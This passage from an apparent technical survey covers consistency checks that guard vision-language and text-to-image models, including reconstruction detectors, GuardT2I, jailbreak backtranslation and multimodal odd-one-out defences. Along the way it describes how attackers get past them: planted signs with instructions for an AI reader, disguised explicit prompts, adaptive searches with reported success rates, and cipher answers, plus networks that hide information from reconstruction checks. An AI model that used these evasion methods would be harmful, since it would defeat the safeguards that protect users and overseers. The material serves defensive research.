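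Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, because a caption can't describe everything in a picture. "Dogs playing in a park" could describe two dogs seen from above or five seen from the side. The image generator has to fill in whatever the caption leaves out, and it may also fail to draw things the caption mentions.

*CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) shows which details captions tend to lose. The model Qwen2-VL-7B described images from CAPability, a benchmark with about 1,000 images for each of nine aspects. A language model then compared the captions with human annotations and scored how correct and complete they were, out of 100. The last column gives the scores after Krestenitis and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to write captions from which a generator could redraw the image.

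| Aspect of the image | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Colour of objects | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Scene | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Style | 74.4 | 81.5 |
| Type of object | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Spatial relations | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Number of objects | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| Identity of a character | 54.8 | 62.7 |
| Camera angle | 38.0 | 38.4 |

Captions conveyed colours and visible text well, but often omitted or misstated the layout, the count and the identity of characters. A photograph of a particular politician may be captioned "a man in a suit", and the generator will then draw a different man.

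People also leave details out of captions. Hagiwara, Mukuta and Harada (2019), in *End-to-End Learning Using Cycle Consistency for Image-to-Caption Transformations*, used bird and flower captions whose writers had been told not to mention the background. The caption "a large gray bird with a long wingspan" doesn't indicate whether the generator should draw the sea or a forest.

MirrorCheck can also use the answer to a question or the name of a class as its text, instead of a description. If someone asks how many dogs are in a photograph, the answer "two" gives the generator almost no information about the image. The system could prompt the model for a separate description, but an attack tuned to the original question might not affect that description. The description would then be accurate, and the check would miss the wrong answer.

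The defender can reduce false alarms by choosing an encoder that is insensitive to small differences in layout, number and identity, but the check will then miss attacks that change only those details. If an attack makes a model report three people in a photograph instead of two, or name the wrong politician, the redrawn picture may be as similar to the input as one generated from a correct caption. Most of MirrorCheck's tests on captioning models used targeted attacks that replaced the whole caption with a random one, which is the easiest kind of change to detect.

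### Attacks that leave the caption accurate

A reconstruction check can detect an attack only if the attack makes the description wrong. Suppose someone photographs a boxed product next to a sign with instructions for any AI system that reads it. A vision-language model may correctly describe a box beside a sign and quote the sign's words. If the generator then draws a matching box and sign, the check passes the image. The system can still cause harm by following the instructions, even though it read the image accurately. In Krestenitis and colleagues' results, captions conveyed visible text better than any other aspect of the image, so the sign's words are likely to reappear in the rebuilt image.

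Misleading text in an image can also make the caption wrong without the check detecting a mismatch. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after they stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on it. If a captioning model made the same mistake, the generator would draw an iPod. A person would see that it looked nothing like the apple, but a check that compares the two images with a CLIP encoder may miss the difference, because the label may push the embedding of the apple towards that of the iPod. An encoder trained only on images should be less prone to this error.

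All the attacks in MirrorCheck's reported tests made small changes to pixel values, so the tests don't cover signs, labels or other text that anyone can see.

### Scoring captions by redrawing them

Researchers also use this loop to judge the quality of captions when there is no attacker. If the picture drawn from a caption resembles the original, the caption probably contains the important information. Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a score called CAMScore on this idea in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*. They compared two images mainly to avoid the modality gap.

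CAMScore compares the original with the redrawn image at three levels. At the lowest level, it measures differences between corresponding pixels. It also computes the cosine similarity of the two images' CLIP embeddings, as MirrorCheck does. At the third level, it uses an object detector to find the objects in each image and pairs them so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. With *f*ᵢ for the embedding of object *i* in the original and *f*′ⱼ for that of object *j* in the redrawn image, the cost of a pair is

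$$\text{cost}(i,j)=1-\cos(f_i,\,f'_j)$$

Each object in the original that has no match in the new image adds a penalty of 1. If the original shows three similar dogs and the new image shows two, the two matched pairs add little to the penalty and the third dog adds 1. CAMScore also compares the positions and estimated depth of the matched objects. A small network trained on human ratings combines the results into one score.

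The table compares CAMScore with CLIPScore. The first three rows are Kendall rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The last row is the share of caption pairs in which the caption most people preferred also scored higher. The middle column gives CAMScore's results without the object comparison.

| Test | CLIPScore | CAMScore without objects | CAMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k, expert ratings | 51.2 | 51.4 | 55.6 |
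| Flickr8k, crowd ratings | 17.7 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Composite | 53.8 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Pascal-50S, choice between two captions | 80.9% | 82.7% | 85.8% |

CAMScore agreed better with people on all four tests. Without the object comparison, however, it was about level with CLIPScore on the first three and slightly better on the last. Redrawing the image therefore seems to add little if the check only compares pixels and whole-image embeddings. The main benefit of a second image is that the check can count and match objects, which MirrorCheck doesn't do.

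Removing the CLIP comparison lowered the correlation with expert ratings the most, from 55.6 to 43.5. Removing the pixel comparison lowered it only to 54.1, which supports Fares and colleagues' decision not to compare pixels.

Cui and colleagues don't specify which human ratings they used to train the final network. They also stopped training when its Kendall correlation was highest, and most of their results use that same measure. If the training ratings came from the test collections, the advantage over CLIPScore would be partly an artefact of that training, since CLIPScore wasn't trained on those ratings.

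CAMScore also has trouble with pictures that aren't photographs. For a drawing of sweets, people rated the caption "a doodle of various sweets" at 0.89 and "a photo of various sweets" at 0.42, but CAMScore scored the second slightly higher (0.58 against 0.52). Cui and colleagues attribute this to the object detector, which fails on drawings.

### Training captioners with the same loop

A score that needs no human captions can also be used for training. In 2019, Hagiwara and colleagues trained a captioner and a generator together on small images of birds and flowers, so that the generator could redraw the image from the caption. Crowdworkers judged the new captions to be better descriptions of the image than those from a version without this training, by 318 to 182 for birds and 310 to 190 for flowers.

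CycleCap applies the idea to modern vision-language models. The model writes eight captions for each photograph, and a fixed generator draws a picture from each. The reward *R*ᵢ for caption *i* is the similarity between its picture and the photograph. Training then compares each caption with the other seven:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here *R̄* is the mean of the eight captions' rewards and *s*_R is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes captions with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. Each caption is compared only with others of the same photograph, so a scene that is hard to draw doesn't count against any of them.

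Krestenitis and colleagues trained four models on about 83,000 photographs without using any human captions, and all four improved. Qwen2-VL-7B's average over the nine aspects in the earlier table rose from 70.5 to 73.7 with the best generator. Its score on a test for invented details rose from 3.85 to 4.02 out of 6. These gains are modest, but they did not come from longer captions, since the model's caption length hardly changed. Two earlier methods, which used redrawn images to build a fixed set of training examples, reached 68.8 and 70.6 on the same nine aspects.

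The similarity measure also matters for training. Krestenitis and colleagues tried three measures on a smaller model. Training with LPIPS, which mainly responds to structure, lowered the model's score on CapsBench, a test of how much a caption conveys, from 69.7 to 64.1. CLIP embeddings raised the score to 71.2, and DreamSim, which combines visual detail with meaning, raised it to 72.1, although CLIP reduced invented details more.

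More informative captions should help a detector like MirrorCheck, because pictures drawn from the captions of clean images would be closer to the originals and fewer would fall below the threshold. Krestenitis and colleagues did not test this. The captions also improved unevenly, by five points on counting but less than half a point on camera angle, so the redrawn pictures would still differ from the originals in many of the same ways.

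Training a model on the loop also makes the loop a less reliable test of that model, as with Wav2Lip and SyncNet. CycleCap's best version learned to write captions for the image generator FLUX.1-dev, which CAMScore also uses to score captions. A high CAMScore could therefore mean that the model had learned wording that suits FLUX.1-dev, without making its captions more informative to a human reader. Krestenitis and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their gains on benchmarks that don't redraw the image.

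## Recovering the prompt from the generated output

MirrorCheck's loop begins with an image, but a similar loop can begin with text. A user types a prompt, a model generates an image or a written answer, and the check infers what prompt would have led to that output. This last step is called prompt inversion. If the user's prompt is close to gibberish but the recovered prompt describes a violent scene, the user has probably disguised the request.

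### Three ways to work backwards

The simplest way to recover a prompt is to have a captioning model describe the generated image, or a language model guess the question from the answer. This needs only the output, so it works even with a closed commercial model. In *Text-to-Image-to-Text Translation using Cycle Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Gorti and Ma (2018) used this idea in training by rewarding an image generator when a captioning network could recover the original words from its pictures of flowers.

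Another way to recover the prompt is to search for one that reproduces the output. The search starts with a guess, measures how close the result comes to the target, and adjusts the words. It needs many runs of the generator, access to its gradients, or a stand-in model such as CLIP. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, instead train a model to predict prompts from outputs and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Their approach covers text and image generators, and they extend it to video. They study prompt recovery as a form of theft, because a well-crafted prompt can be worth money.

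A text-to-image model first converts the prompt into an embedding, which guides image generation. The model's operator can also use a decoder to turn that embedding back into words before any image exists. This requires access to the model's internals.

These methods can give different results. If the image omits half of the prompt, a description of the image will omit it too, but the decoded embedding may still contain it.

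### Reading a disguised request from the embedding

Attackers can write prompts that contain none of the words a filter looks for and still make a text-to-image model draw explicit images. Some of these prompts look harmless and others look like nonsense, but the generator's text encoder gives them an embedding close to that of an explicit request. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, built a detector that decodes this embedding:

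1. The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, as it would anyway.
2. A language model writes out the prompt that the embedding seems to represent.
3. The detector blocks the request if the decoded prompt contains any of 25 listed words.
4. It also blocks the request if the decoded prompt differs too much from what the user typed.

With *p* for the user's prompt, *T* for the text encoder, *D* for the decoder and *τ* for the threshold, the last step blocks the request when

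$$\text{sim}\bigl(p,\,D(T(p))\bigr)<\tau$$

Yang and colleagues trained the decoder on 10 million image captions from the web. They kept explicit captions so that the decoder would learn to write them, but it needed no examples of attacks. In their examples, the decoder reproduced ordinary prompts almost unchanged, with similarities to the originals of 0.90 to 1.00. For disguised prompts, it produced plainly sexual descriptions, with similarities of 0.01 to 0.37.

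The word list is needed for openly explicit prompts, which should decode to very similar text and so pass the comparison. For disguised prompts, nearly all of the detection performance comes from the comparison. Over four collections of disguised prompts, the average area under the ROC curve was 59.7% with the word list alone, 94.6% with the comparison alone and 95.6% with both.

The table compares GuardT2I with OpenAI's moderation tool, which classifies the prompt as typed. The last two columns show the share of ordinary prompts each would wrongly block if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of attacks. People wrote the I2P prompts, and programs generated the rest.

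| Source of attacks | Area, GuardT2I | Area, OpenAI | False alarms, GuardT2I | False alarms, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.9% | 98.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.9% | 73.0% | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| P4D | 98.4% | 95.7% | 41.7% | 25.4% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | 93.1% | 91.9% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| I2P, all prompts | 92.6% | 84.6% | 35.0% | 59.1% |

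GuardT2I did much better than OpenAI's tool on MMA-Diffusion, but OpenAI's tool did slightly better on SneakyPrompt and raised fewer false alarms on P4D. Yang and colleagues overstate the difference in false alarms. They describe GuardT2I's rate as 89% lower than the best competitor's average, but their results give averages of 19.3% for GuardT2I and 27.6% for the competitor, a reduction of 30%. At a false alarm rate of 19.3%, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would come from an attack.

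GuardT2I takes 0.06 seconds to run, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator it protected in these tests, takes about 18 seconds to generate an image. The two can run at the same time, and GuardT2I can stop image generation early.

The detector misses harm that the user states openly if the words aren't on its list. For example, it classified a prompt for a fake news picture of Donald Trump as normal. Yang and colleagues suggest adding his name to the list, but that would also block harmless prompts about him. The detector also raises false alarms on rare terms.

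### An attacker who knows about the decoder

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the generator and the detector. The attacker searched for prompts that would both produce explicit images and resemble their own decoded versions. A weight *α* between 0 and 1 controlled how much the search favoured evasion over explicit content.

At *α* = 0.2, 33% of 100 prompts got past GuardT2I, and 36% of those produced an explicit image, for an overall success rate of 12%. At *α* = 0.8, 71% got past, but only 13% of those produced an explicit image, for an overall rate of 9%. The highest overall rate was 16%, at *α* = 0.5. The attacker's aims of getting past GuardT2I and producing an explicit image therefore conflict. The images from successful attacks also tended to be of lower quality.

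However, 16% probably underestimates the risk. Doubling the length of the search raised the highest success rate to 24%, which suggests the shorter search had not reached its limit. The attacker could also try all six values of *α* on each prompt. The six success rates add up to 75%, so this could work on 16% to 75% of prompts, depending on how much the successes overlap.

*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a later detector that also examines the prompt's embedding, and reports a low success rate for a similar attack. In its tests, an attacker could get past the detector by altering the embedding directly, but could not turn the altered embedding back into a valid prompt. The detector therefore helps against users who can only enter text. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, intervene during image generation, aiming to steer the picture towards a safe version so that the system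 doesn't have to refuse.

### Guessing the request behind an answer

The same idea can protect a language model that answers in text. A jailbreak hides a harmful request inside an elaborate prompt, but a useful answer usually makes the subject obvious. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the answer to recover the request:

1. The model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
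2. A second language model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The first model responds to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

In one example, the user's prompt cast the model as a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century, and the model wrote a plan. The request guessed from that plan was to steal from a high-value target, which the model refused. The check tests whether the model treats a disguised request and a plain one differently, rather than comparing the wording of the two prompts.

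A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless request, so Wang and colleagues added a filter. It computes the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer when the guessed request is the prompt. If this is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system ignores the guess. With Vicuna-13B, the filter raised the average quality of answers to ordinary requests from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 without any defence. The defence lowered the other two models' scores by only about 0.1.

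The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests on which the defence held against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt after seeing the replies. In the last column, the replies came from the defended system, so the attack could adapt to the defence.

| Model | No defence | Backtranslation, attack on undefended model | Backtranslation, attack on defended system |
|---|---|---|---|
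| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |

Backtranslation did far better than paraphrasing the user's prompt, which succeeded only 4% of the time with Vicuna when the attack could adapt. But the tests were lenient. Wang and colleagues counted the defence as failing only when GPT-4 rated the answer's harmfulness 10 out of 10, and each PAIR attack ran for only three rounds, with 20 conversations in parallel.

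Backtranslation only works if the target model would refuse the plain request. Vicuna's developers did not optimise it for safety, so its weak result in the last column makes sense. The defence can also fail if the attacker gets the target model to answer in a cipher that the second model can't read. Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who use the model's internal probabilities to optimise against the whole defence. All three target models date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

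With Vicuna, the defence roughly doubled the time for an ordinary request, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds. The defence's success rate against one attack fell slightly, from 98% to 96%.

More recently, Zhang, Dong and colleagues used a similar backward step for training in *R-C2*. A multimodal model infers a question from its own answer, then answers that question using the other modality, and gets a reward if the two answers agree. They prefer this to a majority vote among answers because a vote reinforces an error that most of the answers share.

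### Ranking images and captions by the round trip

GuardT2I and backtranslation look for disguised requests. A round trip can also measure how well an image matches its text when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, define a score for each direction. For an image *x* and a text *y*, with *G* for an image generator and *F* for a captioning model, the scores are

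$$s(x\to y)=\text{sim}_{\text{image}}\bigl(x,\,G(y)\bigr),\qquad s(y\to x)=\text{sim}_{\text{text}}\bigl(y,\,F(x)\bigr)$$

The left-hand score, used in MirrorCheck and CycleCap, measures how closely an image generated from a caption matches the original image. The right-hand score measures how closely a caption of a generated image matches the prompt.

Computing these scores is slow, so Bahng and colleagues used them to train a smaller model. They collected captions from 11 models and images from 4, and recorded which of two candidates had the higher round-trip score. This gave 866,000 comparisons without any human labels. They then trained a reward model, CycleReward, to give the preferred candidate a higher score *r*. For a pair of captions, with *y*₊ preferred to *y*₋, the loss is

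$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\bigr)$$

where *σ* converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

The round trip alone agreed with human preferences in 55% to 61% of comparisons across five datasets, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The version of CycleReward trained in both directions agreed in 61% to 68%. Training on many noisy comparisons can apparently average out some of the errors in individual round trips.

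The next table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly. DetailCaps-4870 tests detailed captions, using ratings from three vision-language models as the standard. GenAI-Bench tests generated images against human ratings.

| Method | DetailCaps-4870 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| VQAScore, larger model | 50.2% | 64.1% |
| Round trip computed directly | 56.5% | 52.5% |
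| CycleReward | 60.5% | 55.5% |

Reconstruction tests work better for judging captions than for judging whether an image follows its prompt. CycleReward ranked first on detailed captions but well behind VQAScore on generated images. For these images, asking a model directly whether the image matches the prompt looks like the better choice.

In one failure, a generated image matched its prompt, but the captioning model added a detail that wasn't in the image, so the recovered text differed from the prompt and the image lost the comparison. An accurate caption can also score lower because its wording differs from the prompt's.

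### Why many prompts fit one output

Even a perfect captioning model could not recover the exact prompt, because different prompts can produce the same image. "A dog in a park" and "a brown terrier on the grass, sunny afternoon" could both lead to the same picture. An inverter has to choose between them, and Bayes' rule describes how. For a prompt *p* and an output *y*,

$$P(p\mid y)\propto P(y\mid p)\,P(p)$$

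The first factor on the right is the chance that the prompt would produce this output. The second is how common the prompt is. If two prompts would produce the output equally often, the more common one is more likely to be the source.

This helps explain why inversion exposes disguised requests. A nonsense string and a plain sexual description may produce the same embedding, but the plain description is far more common in the captions used to train GuardT2I's decoder. For the same reason, the decoder may replace an unusual word with a familiar one, which would explain GuardT2I's false alarms on rare terms.

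A check that already has the prompt can avoid choosing a single inversion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, show a multimodal model the generated image and measure how probable it finds each token of the original prompt. For *N* scored tokens *w*ₜ and image *y*, the score is

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,y)$$

A faithful image no longer gets a lower score just because the model would have worded the caption differently. The probabilities of individual words can also help locate an error. When a prompt specified two cats and the image showed five, the probability of "Two" fell most.

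Huang and colleagues use the score to compare images made from the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that some words are easier to predict than others. A consistency check with only one image would have to correct for this, for instance by subtracting the log-probability of the prompt without the image. Otherwise an unusual but accurate prompt could score lower than a common but wrong one.

### Meaning that drifts over repeated conversions

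Small errors can build up when a system repeats the round trip. In an experiment by Diesendruck and colleagues, a model generated a picture from the prompt "a happy day", captioned it, generated a new picture from the caption, and kept repeating these steps. The pictures gradually changed from a wedding photoshoot to an ordinary walk in a garden. Each picture still fitted "a happy day" because the prompt left almost everything open, and the generator filled in new details every time.

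Loops that started with an image were much more stable, in one case over 20 cycles. Diesendruck and colleagues attribute this to an image fixing many more details than a short text does. Their method also compares each new picture with the original and corrects the caption, so the stability may not hold without that correction.

The changes are partly systematic. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) repeatedly converts between images and text to find out which concepts a system associates with each other. It assumes that a system tends to replace concepts in its input with ones it associates more strongly, and that many rounds make this tendency easier to measure. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studies the same effect in text by having language models repeatedly translate documents into other languages and back.

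One round trip is therefore usually enough for a consistency check. Each further round would add more of the models' own biases to the comparison and make a clean input look more suspicious.

### When a perfect round trip misleads

A close match after a round trip does not prove that the intermediate version kept the important content. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a counterexample. CycleGAN trains two networks together, in this case one that turns aerial photographs into maps and another that turns maps into photographs. Part of the training penalises any difference between a photograph and its reconstruction from the map.

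The reconstructions were almost perfect and included details that the maps did not appear to contain. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the area as solid grey, but the reconstruction had the same dots in the same places. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

Random noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

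A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and a map with no hidden data can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph exactly. Training required the networks to rebuild it, which they could do only by hiding the missing details in the map.

The hidden pattern also made the second network easy to attack. Chu and colleagues could add a faint signal to virtually any map and make the network produce an aerial photograph of their choice. The signal needed became weaker as training went on, so the network was learning to respond to smaller changes.

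Training the inverter separately from the first model reduces the risk that the two will develop a private code. Backtranslation can use a separately trained inverter with little loss of effectiveness. When three different models were each used to infer the requests sent to Vicuna, the defense's success rate stayed between 92% and 98% across three attacks.

Passing the content through plain text also leaves much less room to hide information. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 colour values, so changing each by at most one level could store about 197,000 bits. A 77-token prompt from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens can store at most 1,200 bits. That still leaves some room, so a captioner trained on the round trip, like CycleCap's, can learn wording that suits a particular image generator.

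Other remedies change the training. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that the network doesn't need to hide them in the picture. *StegoGAN* (2024) lists later methods that stop requiring exact reconstruction or require the translation to withstand small changes to its input. Adding noise or compression only after training is less dependable, because a network trained with the same disturbance could learn a code that withstands it better.

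A very accurate inverter can be a problem for GuardT2I even without any hidden code. The detector relies on its decoder to turn a disguised prompt into plain language. If the embedding contains enough detail for a better decoder to return the exact nonsense the attacker typed, the two texts will match and the attack will pass the comparison. GuardT2I therefore needs a decoder that reproduces ordinary prompts accurately but not strange ones.

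The best inverter for training a model may be a poor one for checking it. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL, a model that both reads and generates images, using its own reading ability to score its pictures. Its result on GenEval, a separate test of image generation, rose by 5.5 points, compared with 4.3 when an outside model gave the scores. They attribute the advantage to what the two halves of BAGEL share, including an image encoder. In a consistency check, a shared encoder is a weakness, so an outside model would be safer.

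## Comparing what a model concludes from each input alone and from all together

Reconstruction checks need a second model to convert an output back into the form of the input. If a system takes several inputs, a defender can skip the conversion and compare the conclusion the system reaches from each input alone with the one it reaches from all of them together. With three or more inputs, the comparison may also show which input is wrong. If a car's camera indicates an empty road but two other sensors indicate a truck, the camera is probably wrong.

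### Finding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, first tested whether ordinary multimodal models already benefit from having spare inputs. They used three tasks with three inputs each:

- recognising actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the motion and the sound
- detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map estimated from a pair of cameras
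- judging whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative from the face, the voice and the words

The attacker altered one input and left the other two intact. In the kitchen videos, this cut an ordinary model's accuracy at naming the verb from 59% to 0.2% or less, whichever input the attacker chose. Averaging the outputs of three separate models hardly helped, probably because one attacked model can produce values extreme enough to outweigh the other two. The attacker didn't need to know how the system combined its inputs, since changes prepared against a model with a single input still lowered verb accuracy to between 0.4% and 2.3%.

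Their defence adds a small network that compares the features extracted from each input. For *k* inputs it produces *k* + 1 probabilities, one for each input being the odd one out and one for none of them. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is "none" for a clean example and the attacked input for an example with one attacked input. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls.

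The system then combines the inputs in *k* + 1 ways. Write *e*ᵢ for the combination that leaves out input *i*, *e*ₖ₊₁ for the one that uses everything, and *o*ᵢ for the network's probabilities. The result is the weighted sum

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\,e_i$$

If the network gives a 90% probability that the camera is the odd one out, the combination without the camera gets 90% of the weight. The camera can still influence the remaining 10%.

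The table shows one measure from each task. "Best earlier method" is the better of two older ways of training a model to cope with a faulty input. The last column is for a model that never receives the attacked input, whose performance is roughly the best this defence could achieve.

| Measure and attacked input | Ordinary model | Best earlier method | Odd-one-out | Attacked input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
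| Verbs, picture | 0.1% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Verbs, motion | 0.2% | 35.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Verbs, sound | 0.1% | 21.3% | 46.5% | 53.9% |
| Cars, camera | 14.3% | 57.2% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars, LiDAR | 1.6% | 46.5% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Opinion, voice | 56.9% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Opinion, face | 51.2% | 64.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Opinion, words | 39.5% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

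Across all measures, the method beat the best earlier one by 7.8 to 25.2 points for action recognition and 19.7 to 48.2 points for object detection. For sentiment analysis, the abstract gives gains of 1.6 to 6.7 points, although the smallest gain in the results table is about 2.5.

The network correctly identified 96% of clean driving examples as clean, but only 67% of clean kitchen videos. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The three driving inputs all show where the same objects are, while the sound of a kitchen may reveal little about the picture. A false positive rate of 33% would make a detector like CIDER impractical, because it refuses to answer whenever it flags an image. It does little harm here because the system still has two good inputs, and accuracy on clean verbs was 61.5%, slightly higher than the ordinary model's.

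These results are more convincing because the attacks were adaptive and the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. But each attack ran for only ten steps, and training used the same kind of attack, so a longer or different one might do more damage.

The defence also assumes that the attacker alters only one modality, and Yang and colleagues restrict their claims to cases with at least three. With two, a mismatch doesn't show which one to leave out. Modalities can also come from the same source. Software normally computes motion from the video frames, and the stereo depth map comes from cameras, probably including the one that took the colour image. The experiments altered each of these inputs digitally while leaving the others untouched, but someone who tampers with the real camera or video file could corrupt two of the three at once.

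Yang and colleagues also compared the final outputs of three single-input models instead of their features. This was less reliable on all three tasks. In the kitchen videos, detection of the attacked input fell from 73–89% to 41–55%. They suggest that the features carry useful context that the outputs have lost.

### Different answers to the same question

A model's final answers also disagree without an attack. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions presented as text, as an image of the text, and partly as text and partly as an image. The questions came from tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, plus a new set of simple equations that no model could have seen in training. The main results include only questions whose text the model could transcribe correctly from the image, so misreading doesn't explain the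 differences.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer to all three forms of a question 90.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3%, GPT-4o-mini 71.3% and the weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-VL2, 6.6%. Most models did better with plain text. In a harder test that also varied the text's font, resolution and colour, GPT-5-mini scored 67.6% and no model exceeded 72.1%. Telling the models to transcribe the image before answering helped some and hurt others.

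A check that flagged every question on which the three answers differed would flag 9.3% of clean questions, even with GPT-5-mini. If one question in 1,000 were an attack and the check caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A check that compared just two of the forms would raise fewer false alarms. Some of the disagreements may also be trivial, since van Sprang and colleagues counted an answer in the wrong format as incorrect.

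Newer models still show the problem, but to very different degrees. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that showing the text as an image lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 11.7 points for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore changed its answer on at least 11.7% of questions, and possibly many more, because changes from wrong to right offset some of the changes from right to wrong.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words with matching pictures, such as a picture of a dog for the word "dog". Every model did worse, with drops ranging from 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4% for the older InternVL2-8B. The longer input didn't cause the drops, because adding blank images of the same size to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point.

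*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found much smaller differences on natural document images, such as pages from scientific papers, than on text rendered specially for the test. It attributes the gap mainly to models writing out less step-by-step reasoning when a question arrives as an image. Because the gap varies with the type of image, a defender can't assume that a benchmark's false positive rate will hold for scanned invoices or photographs of road signs.

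All these tests give the model the same content in each form. In ordinary use, a photograph and a question about it contain different information, so the model will often reach different conclusions from each. A practical check therefore needs an estimate of how much disagreement is normal.

### Four measurements from the first word

FlowGuard, the detector that Yeon and colleagues built, learns this from clean examples. It looks only at the start of the answer, where a model's choice of first token often indicates whether it is about to comply or refuse. A token is a word or part of a word. FlowGuard works in four steps:

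1. It gives the model the user's text without the image and records the probability of every possible first token, *P*ₜ.
2. It gives the model the image with a neutral request, such as "Describe this image", and records *P*ᵥ.
3. It gives the model both the text and the image and records *P*ₘ.
4. It calculates four numbers from the three distributions and flags the input if they are unusual compared with those of clean inputs.

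Two of the numbers measure how far the joint answer departs from what each input would have produced alone. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the joint answer becomes harder to predict from one input:

$$U_v=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\,\Vert\,P_t),\qquad U_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\,\Vert\,P_v)$$

*U*ᵥ is labelled for the image even though it compares the joint answer with the text-only answer, because any difference between the two shows what the image contributed.

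The third number is the agreement *R* between text alone and image alone. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that runs from 0 to 1. The fourth is the reduction in uncertainty *S*, with *H* for entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one token:

$$R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\Vert\,P_v),\qquad S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_m)$$

To see how these behave, imagine a model with only two possible first tokens, "comply" and "refuse". Suppose that the text alone gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, the image alone 0.60 and 0.40, and both together 0.95 and 0.05. The model would probably refuse the text on its own, but adding the image makes it comply. The first divergence, in bits, is

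$$U_v=0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.10}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.90}\approx 2.88$$

The same calculation with the image alone gives *U*ₜ ≈ 0.48. The agreement is 0.79. The entropies of the two separate answers are 0.47 and 0.97, which average 0.72. The entropy of the joint answer is 0.29, so *S* is 0.72 − 0.29 = 0.43.

None of these numbers shows whether the pair is harmful. The high *U*ᵥ shows that the image changed the answer, as it should when someone asks "What is this?" The low *U*ₜ shows only that the joint answer is close to the one from the image alone. Agreement is high, at 0.79, even though one input leads to a refusal and the other leans towards compliance. In Yeon and colleagues' tests on VLSU, a dataset in which harm can arise from the combination of image and text, *R* alone had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.32. This is worse than guessing, because harmful pairs tended to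 agree more than clean ones.

The reduction in uncertainty was the best single measure, with an area above 0.88 on the attack datasets. In the example, though, *S* is almost the same as the average of 0.42 that Yeon and colleagues report for one set of clean inputs. The comparison is rough because their average comes from a model's whole vocabulary, but it shows how an attack that makes the model confident could look normal by this measure.

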